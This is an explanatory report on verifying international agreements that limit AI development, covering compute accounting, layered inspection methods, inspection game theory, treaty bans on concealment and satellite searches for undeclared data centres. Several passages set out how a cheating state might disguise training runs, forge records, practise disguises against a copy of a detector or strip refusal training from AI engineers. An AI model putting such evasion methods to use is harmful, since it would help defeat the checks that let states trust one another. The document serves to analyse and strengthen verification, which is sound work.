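# Will AI help treaty inspectors more than cheaters? Concealment and detection in verifying AI agreements

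## What inspectors would check and what a cheater would have to hide

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In nuclear arms control, states do this with satellites, cameras and visits to declared plants. Several research groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). These would need verification too, and specialised computer chips would take roughly the place that nuclear material has in the older treaties. An inspector here means any party that checks compliance, whether a rival state or an international body, and a cheater means a party that breaks the agreement and tries to hide it. Inspectors could use AI to read satellite pictures, power readings and trade records in bulk, while cheaters could use it to disguise computing work and forge the paperwork.

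Inspections matter because a state that slows its AI work while a rival carries on may lose ground and gain little safety. A dangerous system built abroad can do harm everywhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that states may refuse to hold back unless they can trust others to do the same.

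Most proposals focus on compute, which means both the chips used for AI and the amount of calculation they perform. Researchers measure that calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training uses compute to change a model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the model more capable. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the FLOP in a training run and track the chips. Compute suits this purpose because it is bulky and specific to AI, whereas algorithms and data take up very little space and electricity has countless other uses.

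The RAND scheme covers only work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Roughly, 5,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, or 10.8 million chip-hours.

Inspectors would start from declarations, the formal statements in which a party lists its data centres, its chips and the computing jobs those chips ran. They would then have to establish that the declarations are accurate and complete. A state can do some of this checking without the other side's cooperation through national technical means, its own remote monitoring by satellite, signals intelligence and similar methods. But counting chips in a server hall or fitting a meter to a rack requires access, which states will grant reluctantly because the same halls hold model weights and code that a rival would want to steal.

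### Three tasks and the traces they depend on

Inspectors would need to find undeclared sites. A covert project, AI development that breaks the agreement and is hidden from inspectors, still needs a building, a power supply, cooling equipment and people to install them. It also needs chips, which would have left a factory without ever reaching a declared address. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the missing chips a more reliable sign than the building. They calculate that a site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. They also cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a site of that size does not stand out. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over distant sites, so twenty such clusters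 might do the work of one with 100,000 chips. Even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%, a figure the paper uses for illustration, a determined state could afford it.

Inspectors would do better to watch the factories, since fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced AI chips. But that would not account for the chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart estimated that there were millions of them and knew of no central record of where they had gone.

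At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but must find out what workload, or computing job, they are running. A cheater might disguise a forbidden training run as permitted inference or scientific simulation. Workloads leave physical traces in power draw, heat, electromagnetic emissions and the traffic between chips. Inspectors can read some of these from telemetry, which the chip's own circuits produce, or from off-chip sensors such as power meters, which the inspectors can own. Baker and colleagues describe three warning signs: declared jobs that take longer than they should, chips that use more power than those jobs need, and detailed physical signatures that don't match them.

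In compute accounting, the inspector uses these signs to estimate how much work the chips did, then subtracts the work that the declaration explains. At a site with 20,000 chips, a hidden run of 10.8 million chip-hours, as in the example above, would use a quarter of the ninety-day total, which is hard to explain away. At a site with 100,000 chips it would use 5%, and an inspector whose estimate is off by 10% could miss it. The accounting therefore has to become more precise as the lawful industry grows.

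Inspectors would also have to check that the records are true. A cheater can declare a training run that never took place to hide one that did, or falsify the data that went into it. Such lies leave inconsistencies. An inspector with a secure computer can re-run random segments of a declared job and check that the results roughly match, although a cheater may be able to fake results that pass a simple version of this test. Financial records should also add up, and the declared work should be plausible for the organisation that claims it. As an example of an implausible claim, Baker and colleagues describe a major AI company that reports spending a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulation.

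A party might also declare everything honestly and still break a rule, for example by deploying a model without a required approval. To catch this, inspectors would mostly need to read the declaration and test the model.

Detection probability is the chance that a real violation sets off an alarm. Baker and colleagues reason that for a whole system of checks, it roughly equals the detection probability of the weakest task, because a rational cheater will choose that one. Excellent power meters therefore do little good if inspectors can't find a hidden building. They add the caveat that a cheater could combine small violations, such as a little unexplained work at declared sites and a few undeclared chips elsewhere, into a large one.

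### Six layers of verification

In the RAND paper, Baker and colleagues propose redundancy as the remedy. They group the possible methods into six layers, each of which could in principle cover every task alone.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps signed logs of the work it runs | Researchers have often broken such features, and the inspector may not trust the manufacturer |
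| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power and similar quantities, while trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Parts of the analysis remain unsolved, and the estimates have wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
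| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | States use human, cyber and signals sources | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The table omits satellite images and financial audits, which Baker and colleagues treat as supplements because a capable state could get round either one. They can still help indirectly. A state that puts a data centre under water to escape satellites has to hire one of the few firms that know how to build there, and their employees might talk.

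Baker and colleagues could sketch a plausible answer to every evasion tactic they identified. They drew on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. They expect a cheater to be able to defeat the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

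Scher and Thiergart organise much the same material by what inspectors might need to establish: where the AI chips are, whether known chips are running a large training run, and whether a safety evaluation really tested the model the developer claims. They assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want verification and enforcement together to make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Their most practical point is that access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost at once, whereas in late 2024 chips that can securely verify their own location were at least two years away.

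### What AI adds on each side

The traces described above reach inspectors as images, meter readings, customs entries and computer logs, more than any agency has the staff to read. AI reduces the work of examining each item and makes it practical to compare one kind of record with another. AI may also ease the secrecy problem. A human expert who tests a rival's model learns things the rival wants to protect. An AI system that both sides trust could run the same tests inside a sealed computer and release only a verdict, though Scher and Thiergart warn that this depends on the technology developing favourably.

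AI makes it easier for a cheater to design a disguise. Making a forbidden workload resemble a lawful one, or producing years of consistent invoices and logs, is skilled and tedious work, and a state with capable models can have them try many versions. Large deceptions have long required many people, which helps human inspectors because any of those people might inform. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in the papers on three prominent models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a covert project can use fewer people, which leaves fewer potential informants. Some would remain, including managers and the crews who build and maintain the data centres. Developers could also train the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A cheater would then need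 someone to remove that training, and that person could later talk about it.

Scher and Thiergart worry most about speed. They suggest that with AI at the level of human experts, a state's top-priority operation might look more like 100,000 skilled workers. The most severe threat security planners now consider is an operation equivalent to a thousand such workers with a billion-dollar budget, which very few states can mount. Inspectors can use AI to improve their software, but they cannot quickly replace security features built into millions of chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone today can design a system that would withstand superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Both papers reason about what could happen without measuring which side gains more, and the answer probably differs for satellite images, power meters and forged invoices.

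### US-China talks in late 2026

Governments are not yet close to testing any of this. The current talks between the United States and China grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement. Pressure for something stronger grew over the summer. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank that wants the dialogue to prepare verification measures. In September, seventeen Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek a safety agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI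 safety pact with China* (2026).

The two governments agreed to less. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations that month. On September 25 the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both a day later. The passages from the two statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for the incident channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but not for declarations, inspections or limits on AI development.

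AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That concerns how armed forces use AI, not how anyone develops it, and a week later Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. None of the steps that the two governments announced in 2026 gives an inspector anything to verify about AI development. Domestic rules do not fill the gap, because they have developers in the European Union, the United States and China report on their own systems, and the United Nations' scientific advisers warn in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that self-reporting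 does not replace external verification.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, sets out how the two countries might turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues offer the paper as a basis for dialogue. They say some mechanisms are more mature than others, and they expect practical arrangements to need further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

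Past treaties suggest that politics will decide how much of this inspectors get to use. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using weights they chose themselves. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms scored highest, at about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored about 19, even though biological weapons are hardly less frightening. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the political conditions of the negotiations. For AI, they think reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events are the most feasible, and they expect deep access to systems and training data to be much harder to get.

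## What decides a contest between detection and concealment

An accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors screen 5,000 data centres, two of them covert, with a test that has a detection probability of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average the test will flag 1.9 covert sites and about 50 of the 4,998 lawful ones, so only about 4% of the alarms will be true.

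Inspectors can improve on this by running a second test on the 52 flagged sites. If it has the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, an average of 1.8 covert sites and 0.5 lawful ones will still be flagged, so about 78% of the remaining alarms will be true. The calculation is simpler in odds. Before any test, the odds that a given site is covert are 1 to 2,499. Each alarm multiplies the odds by the detection probability divided by the false-alarm rate, here 95. The odds become about 1 to 26 after one alarm and 3.6 to 1 after two. Halving the false-alarm rate would double the multiplier, while raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% would increase it only to 99.

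The second test also clears some covert sites by mistake, so overall detection drops to about 90%. It is also hard to find two tests whose mistakes are unrelated. A lawful site with unusual cooling equipment might look suspicious in both satellite images and power readings. If half of the 50 lawful sites that failed the first test also fail the second, only about 7% of the remaining alarms will be true.

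False alarms matter because inspectors have to visit sites to check them, and states limit visits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

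The same quotas would limit inspectors in the example above. If both covert sites are among 52 flagged sites, three visits chosen at random will reach at least one covert site about 11% of the time, and seven visits about 25%. After a second, independent test, either quota would usually let inspectors visit every site still flagged.

### Combining several checks

The six layers in the RAND scheme are meant to back each other up. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations together catch 87.5%, because all three miss only one violation in eight. But inspectors have to decide how many alarms justify action. The table shows results for three such checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, at the same 5,000 sites.

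| Inspectors act when | Violations detected | Lawful sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one check sounds | 87.5% | 148 |
| At least two sound | 50% | 1.5 |
| All three sound | 12.5% | Fewer than 0.01 |

A sensible system would probably respond to a single alarm with a cheap follow-up and to several alarms with a visit.

All these figures depend on the checks failing independently. If any disguise that defeats one check also defeats the other two, the three together catch 50%, the same as one check alone. If a shared weakness decides the result in half of cases and the checks are independent in the rest, they catch about 69%.

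AI could make such shared failures more common. An inspectorate might use one model, or several trained on similar data, to read satellite images, meter readings and invoices, and a cheater who learned how to mislead that model could get past several layers at once. A cheater could also use AI to make the parts of a deception consistent, for example by matching forged invoices to disguised power readings. But the layers observe different things, and some evidence, such as an employee's report of a covert project, does not depend on an image classifier. Inspectors can also have separate teams build separate models.

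The nearest thing to an analysis of this comes from computer security. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) suggests that highly optimised tools may find more similar sets of software flaws than people searching by hand do. This would help the defender, who would be more likely to find and repair the flaws an attacker would have used. An inspector who tried to defeat its own detectors with the same kind of AI as the cheater would benefit in the same way. Similar tools on the two sides therefore help the inspector, although similarity among the inspector's own layers of detection helps the cheater. Garfinkel and Dafoe present the benefit to defenders as a possibility, and note that settling the question would take data on how much automated tools' discoveries overlap.

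Layered systems have a good record in nuclear verification, but the evidence is limited. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three kinds of agreement and found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind. Those systems detected every known attempt at serious violation, but they faced at most a few. If there were three attempts, a system with a detection probability of only 37% would still have caught all three one time in twenty, and an attempt that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. Weaker early systems did fail. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

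### When cheating pays

Detection deters a state from cheating only if unpleasant consequences follow. Ikle (1960) made this point for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* and listed possible consequences: a reaction from world opinion, a political response from the injured country, military steps to restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go further.

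Game theorists later put the idea into a formula. Let g be a state's gain from an undetected violation and L its loss if caught. The chance of being caught, q, is the inspection frequency multiplied by the detection probability of each inspection. A cheater then expects (1 − q)g − qL, and a state that complies gets zero, so cheating has no advantage once q reaches g/(g + L). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms control in different symbols.

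If a violation is worth 10 units to the cheater and the penalty is a mild 5 units, the chance of being caught, q, must be at least 10/15, or 67%, to deter it. Inspectors who detect a violation on 95% of visits would have to inspect about 70% of the time. With a severe penalty of 90 units, q need only be 10%, and they could inspect about 11% of the time.

Now suppose that better disguises cut the chance that a visit detects cheating to 50%. Under the severe penalty, inspectors can still deter cheating by inspecting 20% of the time. Under the mild one, they would need to inspect 133% of the time, so even constant inspection would no longer deter it. The damage from AI-assisted concealment therefore depends on how much spare inspection capacity and how strong a penalty the agreement started with.

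The gain from cheating may also be far larger than under older treaties. If a covert project promised a lead worth 1,000 units, the 90-unit penalty would deter it only if the chance of being caught were at least 92%. Daley accepts that an advantage in AI might be durable and decisive, in which case the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring.

Timing also affects L. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has in the past required that it be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. If inspectors discover a training run after the model is finished, they may be certain it happened but have little left to take away.

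False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. If a false accusation causes a lawful state a loss of F, and the false-alarm rate is a, the required chance of being caught in Avenhaus's model rises to (g + aF)/(g + L). With the severe penalty above, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a loss of 50 units per false accusation would raise it from 10% to 15%.

Harsher penalties may not reduce cheating if inspectors respond by checking less often. The economist Gary Becker concluded in 1968 that harsh penalties for crime allow less frequent checks. But as Spengler recounts, Tsebelis objected that this holds only if the chance of detection is fixed independently of the inspector's choices. In practice, inspectors also weigh whether checking is worthwhile. When a harsher penalty makes violations rarer, they have less reason to check, and once they check less, cheating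 becomes attractive again.

In Avenhaus's formula for the case with false alarms, the frequency of cheating at which neither side wants to change its behaviour also depends on the inspector's losses and error rates, not on the size of the penalty. Suppose catching a violation spares the inspector ten times the loss that a false alarm causes, and tests catch 95% of violations. The state then cheats about 0.1% of the time if the false-alarm rate is 1%, and about 1% of the time if it is 10%.

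The inspector can escape this problem by committing itself. Avenhaus considers an inspector that always verifies and credibly announces in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate. It picks the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating, so the state complies. A treaty can make the commitment credible by writing the inspections into its terms, so that no one is tempted to cancel them after a quiet year.

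### Spreading inspections over time

Much of the original theory dates from the test-ban negotiations. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how inspectors should use a fixed number of visits over a fixed period, with seismic events as one example. He also recognised that the other side might tamper with the items that inspectors sample from. For AI, the equivalent would be a declaration that leaves out the jobs most worth checking.

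von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, generalises Dresher's model and gives solutions that anyone can check by hand. In the smallest case there are two periods and one inspection. The cheater can see when the inspector has visited, each visit is certain to catch a violation in progress, and the penalty equals the gain. The inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise wait. It leans towards waiting because a visit in the first period leaves the second one free for cheating. If the state cheats at once, it succeeds two times in three and loses one time in three, so it expects a third of the full gain. It expects the same if it waits to see whether the inspector uses up the visit.

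With twelve monthly periods and three inspections, the cheater expects about 55% of the full gain. Six inspections reduce that to 18%. Keeping three inspections but raising the penalty to nine times the gain reduces it to about 7%. The cheater still expects some gain in every case, because there are fewer inspections than months and the cheater can count the inspections.

Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that commitment also helps the inspector here. As von Stengel presents the result, the inspector decides whether to visit in each period by using a device like a roulette wheel, with odds the other side can verify. The odds are the same as before, but the state now obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. In the two-period case, if the inspector's loss from a caught violation is half the loss from a missed one, commitment halves the inspector's expected loss. The state cheats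 once the last visit has been used, so an annual quota that visibly runs out in October is a poor design. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency, with a public randomising device, instead of a number of visits.

Von Stengel models a state that may violate many times, where later violations may be worth more, as when a series of thefts finally yields enough nuclear material for a bomb. A long covert training run is similar, since most of its value comes at the end. The inspector does not know how far such a project has got, but von Stengel proves that the best inspection schedule is the same however many violations have already succeeded, provided that the penalty at each stage is proportional to what is at stake. The proof assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in progress, and disguised workloads would undermine that assumption.

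### Why inspectors gain from secrecy

In Maschler's model, the inspector announces how likely an inspection is but not when it will happen. Avenhaus compares inspections that a cheater can observe with ones it cannot. In Avenhaus's model, a thorough inspection at the end of the year reveals any violation, and one interim inspection may reveal it sooner. The cheater gains more the longer the violation goes undetected.

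If the cheater can see the interim inspection, the inspector's best choice is to hold it at mid-year. A state that starts cheating in January or just after the visit then goes undetected for six months. If the interim inspection is secret, the inspector should pick a random date in roughly the first 63% of the year, a solution that Avenhaus credits to H. Diamond. This reduces the cheater's expected time before detection to about 4.4 months. These figures assume that the interim inspection never misses a violation and that there are no false alarms. If it catches only half of violations, the expected time is 8 months when the inspection is visible and 7.3 when it is secret, so secrecy cuts only 0.7 months, compared with about 1.6 when the inspection catches every violation.

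Ticket inspectors in Munich lost this advantage. Avenhaus's model predicted that fines would just cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

A cheater who gets hold of the detector has a much larger advantage. Suppose each disguise has a 5% chance of escaping detection. A cheater who must choose one without testing it will fail 95% of the time. A cheater who can first test 50 different disguises on a private copy of the detector has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. The detector's measured 95% detection rate is then almost useless for predicting how it will perform against that cheater. Because AI makes it easier to try many disguises, it also makes access to the detector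 more valuable.

Inspectors can respond by adding a second detector, so that a disguise has to get past both. If the two detectors' blind spots are unrelated, an operator who makes 50 attempts has only about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once, even with copies of both to practise on. Inspectors can also keep the software on their own computers and reveal as little as possible about why a site was flagged, because an operator who learns the exact reason for every alarm can use real inspections as practice.

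A treaty makes such secrecy difficult, because states want to know what a device in their data centre does before they let it in. A possible compromise is to let both sides examine the sensor while the inspector keeps its analysis methods and the timing of its checks secret. The inspected state would then have to accept that it could not fully audit accusations against it, so the inspector would need other evidence to show third parties.

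Daley notes that better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations but also lets them infer more about a rival's lawful work from the same readings. A state that fears this may hand over less data, so improving the inspectors' software can reduce the access it depends on.

### Whether more effort on both sides favours the inspector

If AI multiplies the effort that inspectors and cheaters can put in, it is not obvious who benefits, even when both get the same increase. Garfinkel and Dafoe study this question for military attacks and hacking. They model a contest with a function that gives the attacker's expected success for each combination of attacker and defender investment, then ask what happens as both investments grow in proportion.

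In Garfinkel and Dafoe's hacking model, a piece of software has ten undiscovered flaws. Attacker and defender search at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. At eight each it is back to 1.6, and when the defender finds all ten it is zero. As both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first, while many flaws remain for it to exploit, and then loses ground as the defender finds most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where thin defences leave weak points and a large enough army can hold the whole front.

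They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Fully defending any one point must stop an attack there. The defender must be able to fully defend every point at once. If the defender invests less than that, there must be gaps worth exploiting. And the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at one.

Verification meets the gap condition today, since nobody has a complete record of where existing AI chips are. The condition that fully defending a point must work is plausible for physical checks, since inspectors who count the chips in a hall will notice an extra thousand. It is less plausible for telemetry, which may be useless if the cheater controls the chip that reports it.

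There are only so many chip factories and large buildings, so inspectors with more imagery and more analysts could eventually cover them all. But a cheater can keep inventing new disguises, and lawful workloads change every year, which gives the cheater new things to imitate. Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful long-run case for software has a similar condition, that defenders must find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Treaties also limit coverage by rationing visits and protecting secrets, and more money cannot remove those limits.

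Missile defence is their example of a contest that may never turn in the defender's favour. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, and the defender launches one at each of 100 incoming missiles, 20 get through on average. If both sides launch ten times as many, 200 get through. The defender cannot pack interceptors closely enough to block every missile because they would interfere with one another. Adding sensors can create a similar problem, because each new one adds false alarms that inspectors have to resolve from the same pool of visits.

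The last condition fits verification less well, and the differences mostly favour the inspector. A hacker who fails can usually try again, while a state caught in one violation may lose the whole project and incur the penalty L. Splitting the work across sites increases the risk of being caught. If a state divides a training run among twenty covert sites, and inspectors have an independent 10% chance of finding each one, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. A single small gap in monitoring is also of little use to a project that needs thousands of chips for months.

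So the argument applies best to the search for buildings and chips, where extra effort on both sides should eventually help inspectors. It is much less reassuring about disguised workloads and forged records. AI may also change what a given amount of effort achieves, for example by making one type of disguise far more convincing. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat that as a separate way that technology shifts the balance.

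### Treaties that forbid concealment

Negotiators can also change the contest by making concealment itself a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union first did so in 1972, in the treaty limiting missile defences and the interim agreement on offensive arms. According to the Department of State's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or impede verification through deliberate concealment.

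The next agreement, the 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), defined concealment measures as ones "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification by national technical means". Its ban on concealment covered missile tests as well as deployed weapons. The treaty prohibited shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification, but let each side keep testing the decoys its missiles would use to confuse enemy defences.

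The hardest clause concerned telemetry, the readings that a missile radios back during a test flight. Each side could encrypt them, except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". An opponent of the agreement calls this a "Catch 22" in the US Army's *Engineer Memoirs*. He recalls that the Soviet side promised not to encrypt information that the provisions covered, then refused to have the things the Americans wanted written into the provisions. The later START treaty closed the gap with a simpler rule. It prohibited any practice that denied full access to the readings, according to a 1991 State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*.

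Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research centre at Uppsala University. They counted seven bans on concealment and ten promises not to interfere with national technical means, all in bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI treaty with a clause of this kind would be new, and they think the clause would help.

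A ban on concealment would be useful in an AI agreement mainly because inspectors would have less to prove. An operator who disconnected a power meter or roofed over a cooling yard to block the view from above would be in breach, whatever the chips inside were doing. A ban could also reduce false alarms, because lawful operators would avoid anything that looked like hiding. If it lowered the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 1% to 0.2%, false alarms would fall from 50 to 10, and the share of alarms that were true would rise from 4% to 16%.

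Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. They note that states have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspect had a powerful patron. At the original error rates, an automatic trigger would send inspectors to about 26 lawful sites for every covert one.

The word "deliberately" would lead to arguments about motives, because AI companies have lawful reasons to encrypt their traffic and keep visitors out, such as protecting customers' data and model weights. START's approach suggests listing the readings that must stay open and forbidding any interference with them, whatever the reason. But the quarrel over SALT II shows how much would then depend on the list. If negotiators left out the traffic between chips, a cheater could lawfully hide it.

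A ban on concealment also wouldn't help much against a disguise that works, because an inspector who mistakes a forbidden training run for ordinary inference won't know there is any concealment to report. It would add little at undeclared sites, where the cheater is already breaking the agreement and hiding it.

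## Finding undeclared data centres from satellite images

Inspectors can use satellites to look for undeclared data centres without the other state's permission, and the best time to look is during construction. Builders clear land, lay foundations and roof the halls, then install cooling equipment and generators. Construction of the largest AI sites takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, so even the fastest of these projects would appear in about 70 images. If clouds obscured two-thirds of them, about 24 usable images would remain.

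Sentinel-2 images are free, and their ten-metre pixels show cleared ground and large new buildings. Working out what a building is for takes sharper images, with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or better, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Seeing the small fans on some cooling units takes better than 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, covering China's roughly 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million. An inspector who had to buy images would therefore use the free ones to choose which places to buy sharper images of, although major powers also have their own satellites.

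In the sharper images, analysts look for equipment that sets an AI data centre apart from a warehouse or factory. *Methodology*, by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, lists cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation to bring in power from the grid. Analysts can compare images from different dates to see when each appeared.

Satellites produce more images than people can review alone. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), commercial high-resolution satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day, while an analyst can review about 100 square kilometres a day. Reviewing each million square kilometres would therefore take about 10,000 analysts. If software could discard 99.9% of the area, ten analysts could check the rest. But nobody would check the discarded images, so any covert site the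 software missed would go undetected.

### What public trackers find

Epoch AI publishes a map of large AI data centres, which began with 13 of the largest in the United States, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In November 2025 the map covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

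The first clue often comes from a company announcement, a news report or someone else's database. For example, the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings there, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

To estimate a site's size, analysts count the cooling units and fans and calculate how much heat the equipment could remove. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power demand to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, this mistake produced an estimate of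 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

The method also works in China, at least when nobody is hiding the site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023 to an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment in August 2026. The researchers judged that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because some of its cooling fans showed coloured smears. Moving blades leave these smears because this type of satellite records each colour at a slightly different instant. In March 2026 the researchers saw water vapour above the first building. Another building had no vapour above it and still had a crane over it, so they concluded that it was not yet working at full capacity. They also used an official ceremony and a local government notice as evidence.

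Images can expose false statements too. The Federation of American Scientists study followed a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, when the company had been offered permits for 15. Treaty inspectors would make much the same comparison between a declaration and the site it described.

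Epoch AI's map provides little evidence about whether hidden data centres can be found, because the companies on it mostly announced their projects, applied for permits or built in plain view. A covert project would avoid all three as far as it could. Epoch AI also concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the 46% figure does not mean that the other 54% escaped a search. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, since the buildings can look too generic to identify without a tip about their location.

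### Automated searches and their errors

The same study describes automated detection of data centres as still mainly conceptual, but a small working example exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports results from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, roughly the power drawn by 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

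They attribute the limit to cooling equipment. A site for 10,000 H100s needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which looks odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site for 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one for 100 fits in a 12-metre container. This is a problem for the RAND scheme, because a 6-megawatt site with 5,000 H100s is smaller than anything Clymer's classifier found.

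Even when searching only for data centres above 10 megawatts, inspectors would need a very low false-alarm rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite survey figures showing that 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, or 30,000 in every million. Many of these are probably small rooftop units, and a classifier that also took account of generators and substations could exclude most of them. But if it wrongly flagged even one building in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms per million buildings, far more than they could visit.

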